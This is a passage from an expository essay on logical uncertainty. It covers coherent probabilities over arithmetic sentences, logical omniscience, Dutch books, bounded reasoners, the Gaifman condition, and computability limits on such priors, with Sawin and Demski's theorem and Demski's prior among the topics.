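The chance of making any particular series of choices is then the probability that P gives to their conjunction. The second condition guarantees that the chances of the series that include A add up to P(A). We never make a choice whose probability is 0, so our choices don't contradict PA at any stage. The finished theory is also consistent, because any proof is finite and so can use only finitely many of the choices.

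With two sentences, we could list the cases in a table. With infinitely many, we can't, because however many axioms we add to PA one at a time, some sentence remains undecided, and we can add either it or its negation. So even an infinite list can't include every complete theory. Many distributions give every single theory probability 0, just as every particular endless sequence of fair coin tosses has probability 0. Mathematicians therefore assign probabilities to sets of theories, such as the set of all theories that contain TOP.

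Probability theory usually requires that if infinitely many such sets do not overlap, their probabilities add up to the probability of their union. Our conditions only ever add two numbers, but the stronger requirement follows from them here. If an infinite collection of sentences is inconsistent, some finite part of it is already inconsistent, so the requirement cannot fail for infinitely many sets if it holds for finitely many.

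Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, observe that people describe events in words, while modern probability theory identifies events with sets. The representation result connects the two by matching each sentence with the set of theories that contain it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses a version with models instead of theories, where a model is a structure in which each sentence is true or false. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extend the connection to higher-order logic, a richer language that can also express statements about functions of functions.

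### Why coherence settles the chute

If the machine is certain to deliver its ball, its run ends and PA can derive the outcome, so PA either proves or refutes TOP. TOP therefore has the same truth value in every complete theory that contains PA's axioms, and every coherent assignment that gives those axioms probability 1 must give TOP a probability of 0 or 1. No such assignment can represent the beliefs of the bounded reasoner who studied machine A for an afternoon and arrived at 0.9.

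Garrabrant and colleagues state that a coherent assignment cannot represent uncertainty about the output of any computation that halts. Such an assignment describes what a reasoner could know after thinking forever and proving everything that can be proved.

The difficulty is again logical omniscience. Soares and Fallenstein report that the standard answer in the literature is to treat impossible possibilities as consistent assignments of truth values to all sentences. If those assignments must be consistent with PA, none of them makes it true that the ball is in the wrong chute.

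We could try to allow for doubt by being slightly less than certain of PA's axioms, requiring probability 1 only for truths of pure logic and not for all of PA's theorems. Define the uncertainty of a sentence as 1 minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem, first established by Patrick Suppes in 1966, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The encyclopedia states this for propositional logic, but it also holds for arithmetic, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise.

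Suppose the reasoner gives each of PA's seven elementary axioms a probability of 0.999. If the ball comes out at the top, TOP follows from those seven axioms alone, so

P(TOP) ≥ 1 − 7 × 0.001 = 0.993.

The bound is the same for one gate as for sixty, regardless of the proof's length, because each axiom counts once however many times the proof uses it. To give TOP a probability of 0.5, she would need an average uncertainty of at least 7 percent in statements as basic as x + 0 = x. A person who is unsure where the ball goes doesn't doubt addition that much.

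### What a coherent reasoner can still doubt

If PA is consistent, it leaves some sentences undecided, and coherence allows uncertainty about those. If G is one of them, some complete theories that contain PA include G and others include "not G". A coherent assignment can divide the probability between these two groups in any proportion, so it can give G any value from 0 to 1.

Giving every undecided sentence a probability of 0.5 breaks the conditions. Let H be a sentence that remains undecided after we add G to PA as an axiom. Exactly one of "G and H", "G and not H" and "not G" is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. But PA decides none of the three, so at 0.5 each they would add up to 1.5. Hutter and colleagues discuss a more modest requirement, that every sentence with a model should have a probability above 0. Coherence alone does not guarantee this, because a coherent assignment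 can put all its probability on a single complete theory, which gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1.

Some of the undecided sentences are about machines. If a machine has unlimited memory, its ball may go round forever without PA being able to prove it. TOP, the statement that the ball reaches the top chute after some number of steps, is then false, but some complete theories contain both TOP and PA's axioms. Such a theory also contains the statements that the ball is not there after one step, after two steps, and so on for every number we can write out. No finite collection of the theory's statements leads to a contradiction, so the theory is consistent. A coherent reasoner may therefore give TOP a probability of 0.9 although the ball never comes out, and no proof in PA will show that she is wrong.

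The Gaifman condition excludes this case by requiring the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. One can instead strengthen the axioms. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) considers a version of PA that allows infinitely long formulas, such as "x is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on". Induction then applies to that formula and excludes any structure with elements other than the ordinary numbers. Every true sentence of arithmetic is provable in this system, so an assignment coherent with it gives them all probability 1.

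Ordinary coherence thus permits uncertainty only about sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove, but the man with the plans of the box is uncertain about something he could deduce if he had enough time.

### Which relations should a bounded reasoner respect?

A reasoner with limited time has to give up some of the coherence conditions, but not all of them. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if she is certain of a short contradiction such as "0 = 0 and not 0 = 0", she is hardly treating the sentences as logical sentences. But respecting every implication would take unlimited powers of deduction, since some implications require enormously long proofs.

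Respecting only the obvious implications is a natural compromise, but these can form a long chain. For the machine with sixty gates, let Sₙ describe the position after n lifts. S₀ is certain, and anyone who looks at the gates can see that each sentence implies the next. If the reasoner respects every one of these implications, her probability can never fall along the chain, so she must be certain of the last position and hence of TOP. To hold TOP at 0.9, she has to let her probability fall somewhere. She could spread the loss of 0.1 evenly over the roughly 1.15 × 10¹⁸ lifts, making each sentence less probable than the one before by under 10⁻¹⁹. Her assignment would be incoherent, but she would be very unlikely to notice anything wrong in any single comparison.

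Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, propose requiring coherence only locally. They represent one state of mind by a family of probability assignments, each tied to a particular choice, and new batches of "obvious" logical information become available as the reasoner's attention shifts. Such a reasoner could accept each link of the chain when she considers it, without having to accept the whole chain at once. The proposal still depends on dividing obvious from unobvious information, and what is obvious to someone who has recognized the gates as a binary counter may not be obvious to someone who hasn't.

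Paul Christiano worked on the same difficulty in a 2014 MIRI report. Its abstract describes the main technical problem as relaxing logical consistency to suit a bounded reasoner while still letting the reasoner draw useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) acknowledged that probability theory offers no guidance on which probabilities are reasonable for claims that a reasoner could compute but hasn't. Researchers had to choose desirable properties by intuition and then find out which were possible.

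The fourth column of the table shows the desired kind of partial coherence. The reasoner gives TOP and ODD the same probability because she has seen that they are equivalent, although she has not worked out whether either is true. The coherence conditions do not determine which relations she should respect at that stage and which can wait until she has had more time to think.

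## Can it be reasonable to be unsure of something that follows from what one knows?

A defender of full coherence would say that the bounded reasoner's doubts about the ball are understandable mistakes. Her probability of 0.5 for TOP is incoherent if the machine is certain to deliver its ball, and anyone who works out the answer can offer her a bet she is certain to lose.

### The bet

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if TOP is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner gives TOP a probability of 0.5, so she considers $50 a fair price and will buy or sell a ticket for that amount. A dealer who spends the night simulating the machine can make her lose $50 whether TOP is true or false. If he finds that it is true, he buys a ticket from her for $50 and she has to pay out $100. If he finds that it is false, he sells her a worthless ticket for $50.

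Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book. Some Dutch books take the dealer much less work:

| Her prices for $100 tickets | What the dealer does | What he needs to know | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP $60, "not TOP" $60 | sells her both | only her prices | $20 |
| TOP $55, ODD $75 | buys TOP from her, sells her ODD | that TOP and ODD are equivalent | $20 |
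| TOP $50 | buys TOP from her or sells it to her | whether TOP is true | $50 |

Someone who pays $60 for each of two tickets, only one of which can win, could find her error by adding the two prices. The reasoner who priced TOP and ODD differently could find hers by noticing that the outlet flap flips at every lift. But finding fault with the price of $50 requires working out where the ball goes.

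Whether that last bet is a Dutch book depends on which cases "whatever happens" covers. The ball goes the same way in every logically possible case, so she loses in all of them. She could reply that a dealer who has peeked at a coin will also beat her, yet nobody calls her irrational for pricing heads at $50. The defender of coherence will answer that she lacked evidence about the coin, but had all the evidence she needed about the machine and just hadn't done a night's computing. So they disagree about whether rationality required her to do that computing. One could instead judge her prices only against dealers with limited computing power, an idea that Garrabrant and colleagues later made precise.

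### The cost of thinking

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the problem against his own theory in 1967. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would need to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not show it.

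Suppose that naming the digit correctly wins $10 and that computing it costs $50. A blind guess among the ten digits wins $1 on average. Computing the digit raises that to $10, but the $9 gain is less than the $50 cost, so guessing is sensible. Standard theory cannot reproduce this comparison because it already assigns the correct digit a probability of 1, which makes the computation worthless even when it is free.

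Elga and Rayo describe a case where this conclusion is harder to accept. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson has never thought about the problem, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Under standard theory, Watson is already certain of the answer and gains nothing by looking, so even the small effort of reading the note would be irrational. Elga and Rayo expect even people who think only omniscient agents are fully rational to agree that looking is reasonable, given Watson's abilities.

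### Coherence with what she has worked out

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He made coherence depend on what a person knows about logic, not on logic itself. Two sentences must have the same probability only if she knows they are equivalent, and a case remains possible for her until she knows it is not. Hacking also allowed that someone may know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B. By this standard, the price of $50 on TOP is coherent until she finds out where the ball goes, while the prices of $55 and $75 become incoherent as soon as she notices that TOP and ODD are equivalent.

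This answers the Dutch book argument, but it also means that someone who avoids thinking, and so never combines the things she knows, will rarely be incoherent. Elga and Rayo argue that if Watson understands the word "and", it would be irrational for him to find "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". This seems right even if he has never compared the two.

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) takes a different approach and assigns probabilities to the implications themselves. Garber wanted to explain how known facts can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. Astronomers were already certain of the orbit, so updating on it again could not change any probabilities,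 yet Einstein's result seemed to support his theory strongly. Garber's explanation was that physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory implies the orbit.

To represent this, he added a new sentence, "A implies B", for each pair of sentences in the original language. The new sentences are atomic, meaning that the rules of probability treat them as having no internal structure, so they can have probabilities between 0 and 1. One extra condition connects them with their intended meaning by requiring B to be true whenever A and "A implies B" are both true.

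His method repairs a mistake that the bounded reasoner made with the two machines. With "top" at 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, she moved from 0.5 to 0.75 for machine A when the ball came out at the top. Suppose she now finishes tracing A's plans and finds that they imply "top". If she had no reason to link what A's plans imply with which machine is in the box, her earlier probabilities were:

| Machine in the box | A's plans imply "top" | Probability beforehand | Chance of "top" | Probability together with "top" |
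|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| A | no | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B | yes | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| B | no | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to 0.6, and machine A's share is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, as before. Her deduction removes the rows marked "no" and raises the probability of machine A to 0.45 / 0.585, or about 0.77. She would have reached the same figure if she had finished the deduction before anyone dropped the ball. The ball's exit was old evidence by the time she finished, but the deduction made it slightly stronger evidence for machine A.

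Garber's reasoner must still recognize every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", and some are very hard to recognize. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that solutions like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and cannot explain how old evidence supports a theory, but that ordinary Bayesian methods can. Even if he is right about scientific evidence, a reasoner could still use Garber's sentences to keep track of which implications she has established.

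Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, requires coherence only within a limited set of sentences. For the flap machine with sixty gates, that set might contain TOP, ODD and their combinations, but not sentences about the billion billion intermediate positions of the gates. A step-by-step proof of TOP would have to use those sentences, so a reasoner who isn't considering them doesn't have to take the proof into account. As she considers more sentences, she has to respect more of the logical relations between them.

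Gaifman cites the randomized tests for prime numbers published in the 1970s by Michael Rabin and by Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen. These tests are perhaps the clearest practical case for logical uncertainty. Arithmetic alone determines whether a number is prime, but proving the answer for a large number may be slow. Each round of the Solovay–Strassen test picks a number at random and does a quick calculation with it. A prime always passes, while an odd number that is not prime passes at most half the time. If an odd number passes twenty rounds, either it is prime or something with a chance of less than one in a million has happened.

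To turn this into a probability, one also needs a starting figure. Of the odd numbers with about a hundred digits, roughly 1 in 115 is prime. After twenty passes, the probability that a randomly chosen one is not prime is therefore at most

(114/115 × 2⁻²⁰) / (1/115 + 114/115 × 2⁻²⁰),

which is about 1 in 9,000. Another ten rounds would make it about a thousand times smaller. Cryptographers choose large primes by tests of this kind. If it were irrational to be unsure of anything that arithmetic settles, they would have no rational way to decide how many rounds are enough.

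Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane examined these proposals in a 2012 paper on what kind of uncertainty this is. In a 2019 talk, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, they restated Savage's challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn by mere thinking, and they distinguished two existing strategies. One relaxes the rule that whoever gives probabilities to some statements must also give them to every combination of those statements. The other comes from I. J. Good, who imagined a statistician with an assistant, or "stooge", who withholds part of the data. The statistician can reason coherently from what the assistant reports. But a reasoner who sets aside part of what she knows in this way breaks the principle of total evidence, which requires her to use all of it.

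Seidenfeld and colleagues propose instead to measure how incoherent a person is. In a simple version, we divide the loss that a dealer can guarantee by the size of the stakes. At $55 and $75, the reasoner loses $20 for certain on $100 tickets, a rate of 0.2. She can bring this to zero without knowing whether TOP is true, by setting the two prices equal. But for the price of TOP alone, the guaranteed loss is the difference between her price and the ticket's true value, which she can't calculate until she knows whether TOP is true. The measure can therefore help her correct prices that violate the relations she has found, but it can't help her find relations she has missed.

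### If a falsehood implies everything

A reasoner who gives positive probability to false mathematical statements seems to face another problem. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion). A statement that the axioms of arithmetic refute therefore implies every statement when combined with those axioms.

Bloom and Demski's entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, applies this to whether the googolth digit of π is even or odd. The reasoner doesn't know which it is and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the digit had the parity it doesn't actually have, anything would follow, including that she wins $1 billion. So she should be willing to pay $500 million for a bet on the digit, which is absurd.

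The labels cause part of the trouble. She gives 0.5 to "the digit is odd" and 0.5 to "the digit is even". She does not give 0.5 to "the digit has the parity that it does not have", which she can refute at once. The argument needs a definite false statement, so suppose the digit is in fact odd and consider "the digit is even". To value the bet, she needs

P(billion | even) = P(billion and even) / P(even).

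Under a fully coherent assignment, "even" has probability 0, so the fraction P(billion and even) / P(even) is undefined. The bounded reasoner gives "even" a probability of 0.5, so for her the fraction equals 1 only if she also gives 0.5 to "billion and even". If she respects only the implications she has derived, as Hacking suggests, she has no reason to give it 0.5. Suppose she puts her chance of winning $1 billion at one in a billion and sees no connection between winning and the digit of π. Then P(billion | even) is also one in a billion, and the case where the digit is even adds 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ × $10⁹, or 50 cents, to her expected winnings.

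She might eventually prove that "even" implies "I win $1 billion". But the axioms of arithmetic contain nothing about her winnings, so she can replace "I win" with "I do not win" throughout any such proof and get an equally valid proof that "even" implies "I do not win $1 billion". Together the two proofs refute "even", and its probability falls to 0 before she has paid anything. She has to make this check, because a reasoner who stopped after the first proof would still overpay.

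### Impossible worlds

If she can doubt TOP when it is true, a description of her state of mind needs cases where it is false. Philosophers often call such cases worlds, and a common proposal is to add impossible ones. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, treats a world as something at which some sentences are true and others are not. In the most permissive version of the proposal, every set of sentences has a world where exactly those sentences are true, even if they contradict one another.

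With such worlds we can produce any probabilities we like. To give three sentences the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, we assign:

- 0.2 to a world where all three are true
- 0.4 to a world where only the first two are true
- 0.3 to a world where only the first is true
- 0.1 to a world where no sentence is true

The first sentence then has probability 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, and it could be "0 = 0 and not 0 = 0". The worlds impose no rules on how the sentences relate, so a theory must add its own rules to exclude such assignments. Elliott complains that when one models belief without degrees in this way, the worlds do no more than a list of the believed sentences would.

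His main objection is that if impossible worlds are included, at least half of the reasoner's attitudes would have contents that nobody could state. In a probability model, a proposition is a set of worlds, and a model that gives a probability to the set where TOP is true must also give one to the set of remaining worlds. If all the worlds are possible, those are exactly the worlds where "not TOP" is true. But some impossible worlds make both sentences true and others make neither true, so no sentence is true at exactly the worlds where TOP is not. Every proposition that a sentence expresses therefore has a counterpart that no sentence expresses. Conjunction has a similar problem, because "TOP and ODD" can be true at a world where TOP is not.

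Elliott doesn't mind if a few propositions are inexpressible, but he finds it implausible that this is the norm. One could exclude inexpressible propositions by restricting the worlds so that for each sentence, another is true exactly where it is false, and for each pair of sentences, a third is true exactly where both are true. He shows that the first of these added sentences must then be logically equivalent to the original's negation, and the second to the pair's conjunction. The proof needs only the mild assumption that for any three mutually consistent sentences, some world makes all three true and none of their direct negations true. The reasoner in the restricted model is again nearly infallible about logic.

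A defender of impossible worlds could instead drop the requirement that every combination of propositions has a probability. Elliott's argument doesn't rule this out, but many standard results of probability theory depend on the requirement. Or she could treat the inexpressible sets as only a formal device and interpret just the probabilities of sentences. That may be enough for someone who only wants probabilities for sentences of arithmetic, but she would have to give up the claim that the model describes a person's beliefs.

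Elga and Rayo point out a further problem for decisions. Suppose someone has to press a piano key with her left hand and can use her ring finger, which is both the second from the left and the fourth from the right. An incoherent reasoner may assign different expected values to "use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right", although they describe the same action. A theory of choice then has to specify which description to use and explain why. The same problem arises when she updates on evidence that she could describe in more than one way.

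### A divided mind

Elga and Rayo avoid this by representing a person with a family of probability assignments, each of which is coherent. In their example, two people are trying to find an English word that ends in "MT". Both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one of them thinks of it. The other has the information for the purpose of writing an essay but not for filling in the blanks. An access table lists such circumstances and the assignment that applies in each, and a person should choose whatever has the highest expected value by that assignment.

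Thinking then changes the table. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun (S) and wind (W) is true:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

If Watson gives the sentence a probability of 0.3, the bet seems to be worth £30 − £5 = £25. But he can also examine the sentence part by part. The first bracket is true exactly when S is, the last is true exactly when W is, and the part between them is true exactly when S and W are not both true. With each part, he learns how its connective works and updates on that information. After the last part, he gives the sentence probability 0 and declines the bet.

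In this theory, a person chooses whether to think and what to think about. Watson should look at a part he hasn't considered if he expects that to be worth more than acting immediately or remembering his childhood. This makes the allowance for the effort of thinking that Savage asked for. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that it threatens a regress, because deciding whether to think also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to spend time on that decision. At some point a person has to act without weighing the effort of the deliberation that led to the action.

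Even Elga and Rayo's local requirement can be too demanding. Suppose a poker player knows that the next card is an ace with probability 4/52, a heart with probability 13/52, and both with probability 1/52. If she has "ace" and "heart" in mind, the simple version of the theory requires her to give "ace or heart" a probability of exactly 16/52 at once. Elga and Rayo, who credit the example to Dogramaci, agree that people could reasonably get this wrong. They expect that no neat formula will describe what is obvious to ordinary people.

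A deeper objection is that the table represents doubt about language rather than mathematics. Each assignment in it is a coherent distribution over possible worlds, and mathematics is the same in all of them. To leave room for doubt, Elga and Rayo use worlds where words such as "and" work differently. The reasoner can then be unsure whether the sentence TOP is true, but not of the mathematical fact it states. Yet the man with the plans of the box understands the notation, and his question is about the ball. Elga and Rayo reply that we should judge what a person believes by how she tends to act across the whole table, including what she would say and infer, not by any single row. On this view, the man can doubt the mathematics even though no row represents a world where it is different.

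The divided mind seems the better model for choices, because ordinary decision theory still applies in each circumstance. It fits less well with a program that keeps a single probability for each sentence of arithmetic, as Soares and Fallenstein propose. Such a program must either use one incoherent assignment or track which assignment applies at each moment.

### Is omniscience still the ideal?

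Some philosophers accept all of these models as descriptions of human beings but still hold that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. Elga and Rayo cite Declan Smithies (2015), who distinguishes ordinary standards, which allow for human limits, from ideal standards, which do not. He holds that the logical facts themselves justify belief in logical truths, and that reasoning lets a person use a justification she already has.

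The best defense of logical omniscience as an ideal starts from how people criticize one another. We fault someone who believes a short contradiction, and we fault a logician who misses a slightly longer one, because she could have found it. Better reasoners have to meet higher standards, and there seems to be no point at which a contradiction is so well hidden that believing it is not a flaw. If we keep raising the standard, we arrive at omniscience. The reasoner's own conduct also seems to support the ideal, since she spends an afternoon on the plans because she would rather have the right answer than a probability of 0.9.

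Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, hold that a rational person need not be certain which logic is correct. Their example is someone unsure whether to accept classical logic or intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" for every A. They find it "wildly implausible" that she must give classical logic a probability of 1. If they are right, the ideal reasoner may doubt some classical truths. But this would not justify doubt about TOP if the ball is certain to come out. Intuitionistic arithmetic can also carry out any finite calculation, so both logics would then settle TOP in the same way, and someone who splits her confidence between them must still give TOP a probability of 0 or 1.

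A stronger reply is that the ideal gives poor guidance to anyone who falls short of it. Two people could face a hundred machines, half of which send the ball to the top, with no time to study any of them. One gives "top" a probability of 0.5 every time. The other guesses, is certain of each guess, and is right about half the time. A common score for a probability is its squared distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The cautious person scores 0.25 on every machine. The guesser scores 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, so she averages about 0.5, which is twice as bad. Yet her probabilities are all 0 or 1, like an omniscient reasoner's, and match that reasoner's exactly on about half the machines.

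Smithies can accept this result because he allows for separate ordinary standards. An omniscient reasoner would score 0 on every machine, which is a good reason to compute more when time permits. But neither person can use that fact to choose a probability before computing, and at that stage the cautious 0.5 is the more reasonable choice.

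## Can a computer hold or approach such probabilities?

A bounded reasoner whose probabilities are not coherent might still aim for a coherent assignment and compute successively better approximations to it. No program can compute a coherent assignment that gives PA's axioms probability 1, even with unlimited time for each sentence. Programs can get ever closer to some of these assignments, but not to the ones that are best at learning general rules from examples.

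### Why no program can compute one

Suppose a program could compute such an assignment P. Given any sentence and any margin of error above 0, it would eventually print the sentence's probability to within that margin. We could then use the program to build a complete theory.

We list the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and call the first one φ. P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The program may never be able to determine which is larger, because estimates of finite accuracy cannot show that two probabilities are equal. But it can estimate both to within 1/6 and keep the sentence with the larger estimate, which then has a probability of at least 1/3. It next splits that probability between the case where the second sentence is true and the case where it is false, estimates both parts to within 1/18, and keeps the one with the larger estimate, whose probability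 is at least 1/9. After n sentences, the conjunction of everything it has kept has a probability of at least 1/3ⁿ.

This number shrinks quickly but never reaches 0. If the choices contradicted PA, PA would refute their conjunction, which would then have probability 0. So the choices never contradict PA, and they eventually settle every sentence. A program can decide whether a given sentence belongs to the resulting theory by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence. The theory would therefore be a complete and consistent formal system that includes PA, and Gödel and Rosser proved that no such system exists.

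*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses the same construction to rule out assignments that are Σ₁-definable, which roughly means that a program can list the facts that fix their values. A program that printed better and better lower bounds would not be enough, because a lower bound for "not A" also gives an upper bound for A. A coin-tossing program could not always produce a complete theory containing PA either, because we could then compute the chance that each sentence ends up in the theory, and those chances would form a computable coherent assignment.

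### Getting closer without knowing how close

An assignment is computably approximable if a program can print, for each sentence, an endless sequence of estimates that converges to its probability. The program doesn't have to bound the remaining error.

The halting problem shows how much weaker approaching a probability is than computing it. A program can simulate a machine with unlimited memory and print 1 as its estimate of the probability that the machine never halts. If the machine halts, the program prints 0 from then on. The estimate changes at most once, so it always converges to the truth. But as long as the program prints 1, an observer may be unable to tell whether the estimate will change.

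A program can approach a complete theory containing PA in the same way. At stage t, it goes through the sentences in order and spends t steps on each, looking for a contradiction with PA and its earlier choices. If it finds none, it keeps the sentence, and otherwise it keeps the negation. The first k choices form a binary number, with 0 for each sentence kept and 1 for each negated. When a longer search changes any of these choices, the leftmost digit that changes always goes from 0 to 1, so the number can only increase. It can therefore change at most 2ᵏ − 1 times, and every choice eventually becomes final.

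This works because a program can detect any wrong choice in a finite time. *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) expresses this by calling the complete extensions of PA an effectively closed set. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) notes that some of these extensions are also "low", meaning that the halting problem for programs that can look up sentences in the extension is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

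We could give probability 1 to every sentence in the finished theory and 0 to every other sentence. This assignment is coherent, gives PA's axioms probability 1 and is approximable. But it is certain about every sentence that PA leaves undecided, and the order of the list determines whether each one gets 1 or 0. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask for an approximable assignment that is also a satisfactory logical prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner starts with before making any deductions. Garrabrant and colleagues later showed that the probabilities a program computes can converge to a coherent assignment while meeting much stricter standards along the way.

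### Learning a rule from its instances

Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior that could learn general rules. Picture an endless row of sealed boxes numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and add a symbol T to the language of arithmetic, so that T(n) means that box n drops its ball into the top chute. As a reasoner sees one box after another do this, her confidence in "for every x, T(x)" should approach 1. Coherence alone does not guarantee that. The rule implies each of its instances, so

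P(∀x T(x) | T(0) ∧ … ∧ T(n)) = P(∀x T(x)) / P(T(0) ∧ … ∧ T(n)).

Suppose the rule starts with probability 0.2. If the probability in the denominator falls toward 0.2 as n grows, her confidence in the rule approaches 1. If it falls only toward 0.5, her confidence never exceeds 0.4, however many boxes she sees. The other 0.3 of that 0.5 is the probability of complete theories in which T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on all hold but the rule does not. In a model of such a theory, the exception is a box whose number is larger than every ordinary number.

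The Gaifman condition gives these theories a total probability of 0. For every formula A(x), it requires that

P(∀x A(x)) = the limit of P(A(0) ∧ A(1) ∧ … ∧ A(n)) as n grows.

Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm a rule from its instances exactly when it satisfies this equation for the rule and gives the rule a positive probability. The probability must be positive because no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

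A condition named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that events of probability zero do not happen, ensures that rules start above 0. It gives a positive probability to every sentence with a "separating" model. Roughly, this is a model in which, whenever a sentence truly states that something exists, the language has a name for an example. Sentences that have a model of any kind cannot all have positive probability. For example, a machine's ball may go round forever although PA cannot prove it. The sentence that joins this machine's TOP to PA's seven elementary axioms then has a model, but only one with numbers beyond the ordinary ones, so the Gaifman condition gives it probability 0.

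Hutter and colleagues show that a prior meeting both conditions exists for any language with a countable set of symbols. We can construct one by listing the sentences that have separating models, choosing one such model for each, and giving the models weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list has a positive probability, and the mixture satisfies the Gaifman condition because each model does. But a program could not carry out this construction, because it could not determine which sentences belong on the list or what is true in the chosen models.

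### What the condition does to arithmetic

In the boxes example, the reasoner can be uncertain about T because PA has no axioms about it. If PA's axioms have probability 1, the Gaifman condition removes all uncertainty about purely arithmetical sentences.

PA can settle any sentence without quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"), such as 2 × 3 = 6, by calculation, so its probability is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that A(0), A(1) and so on already have such probabilities. The condition makes the probability of "for every x, A(x)" the limit of the probabilities of the finite conjunctions "A(0) and ... and A(n)" as n grows. If every A(n) is true, each conjunction has probability 1, so the limit is 1. If A(7), say, is false, every conjunction that includes it has probability 0, so the limit is 0. The same reasoning covers "there is an x such that A(x)", because it is the negation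 of "for every x, not A(x)". Every sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, and we can add these one at a time. The condition therefore forces every sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

No program can produce estimates that converge to the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic. Suppose one did. Using Gödel's methods, we can write a sentence L that is equivalent to "from some stage on, the program's estimates for L stay below 1/2". If L is true, the estimates converge to 1 and so don't stay below 1/2, which makes L false. If L is false, they converge to 0 and eventually stay below 1/2, which makes L true. Both cases are contradictory, so the program cannot exist. This argument is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic can define which sentences of arithmetic are true.

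### Sawin and Demski's theorem

A designer might keep the Gaifman condition only for the simplest rules. A Π₁ sentence has the form "for every x, A(x)", where a finite calculation can check A for any given number. An example is "the ball never comes out", which means that for every x, the ball is not out after x steps. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that B(x, y)", where a finite calculation can check B for any given pair of numbers. An example is "whatever number we set on the machine's dial, the ball eventually comes out".

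Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that even this partial condition has a serious drawback. If a program computes and keeps revising probabilities that converge to 1 for every true Π₁ sentence and meet some plausible coherence requirements, then some short true Π₂ sentences have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. Their report came out of a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released it in December 2014.

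A short argument shows how this happens, even with a limit of exactly 0. It needs only one coherence requirement, that a sentence has probability 0 if PA refutes it from a sentence of probability 1. Gödel's methods give us a sentence D that is equivalent to "however long we wait, and however small a positive number we pick, a later estimate for D falls below that number". D is a Π₂ sentence, and because the estimates converge, it is true exactly when its limiting probability is 0.

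Suppose D were false. Then, for some stage and some positive number 1/k, every later estimate for D would be at least 1/k. That statement would be a true Π₁ sentence, so it would have probability 1. It would also refute D, so D would have probability 0. The estimates for D would then fall below 1/k, a contradiction. D is therefore true, so its limiting probability is 0.

A fully coherent assignment that is approximable cannot even give probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence. If it did, a program with access to the answers to the halting problem could compute it to any accuracy and, by keeping the side with the larger estimate as before, build a complete theory that contains PA and every true Π₁ sentence. Rosser's version of Gödel's argument also rules this out, because it still works when both the program and the theory are given these answers.

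A designer therefore has to give up approximability, weaken coherence, or accept permanent doubt about some true Π₁ sentences. Hutter and colleagues give up approximability. If a designer keeps approximability and weakens coherence to gain certainty about all true Π₁ sentences, her program will still disbelieve some true Π₂ sentences. Permanent doubt seems the least harmful choice, because it affects only sentences that PA cannot prove, and a reasoner who still gives a sentence a positive probability can change her mind about it.

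### Demski's random theories

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) had already proposed an approximable prior. It starts from a standard method of predicting a series of bits, based on what a universal computer prints when fed random bits. If the nth bit represented the truth value of the nth sentence, this method would not take into account that the bits stood for sentences, so it would leave some probability for "not A" even given that A is true.

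Demski instead draws sentences at random and builds a theory from them:

1. Generate a random sentence from a grammar that chooses each symbol with a fixed probability.
2. If it contradicts the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

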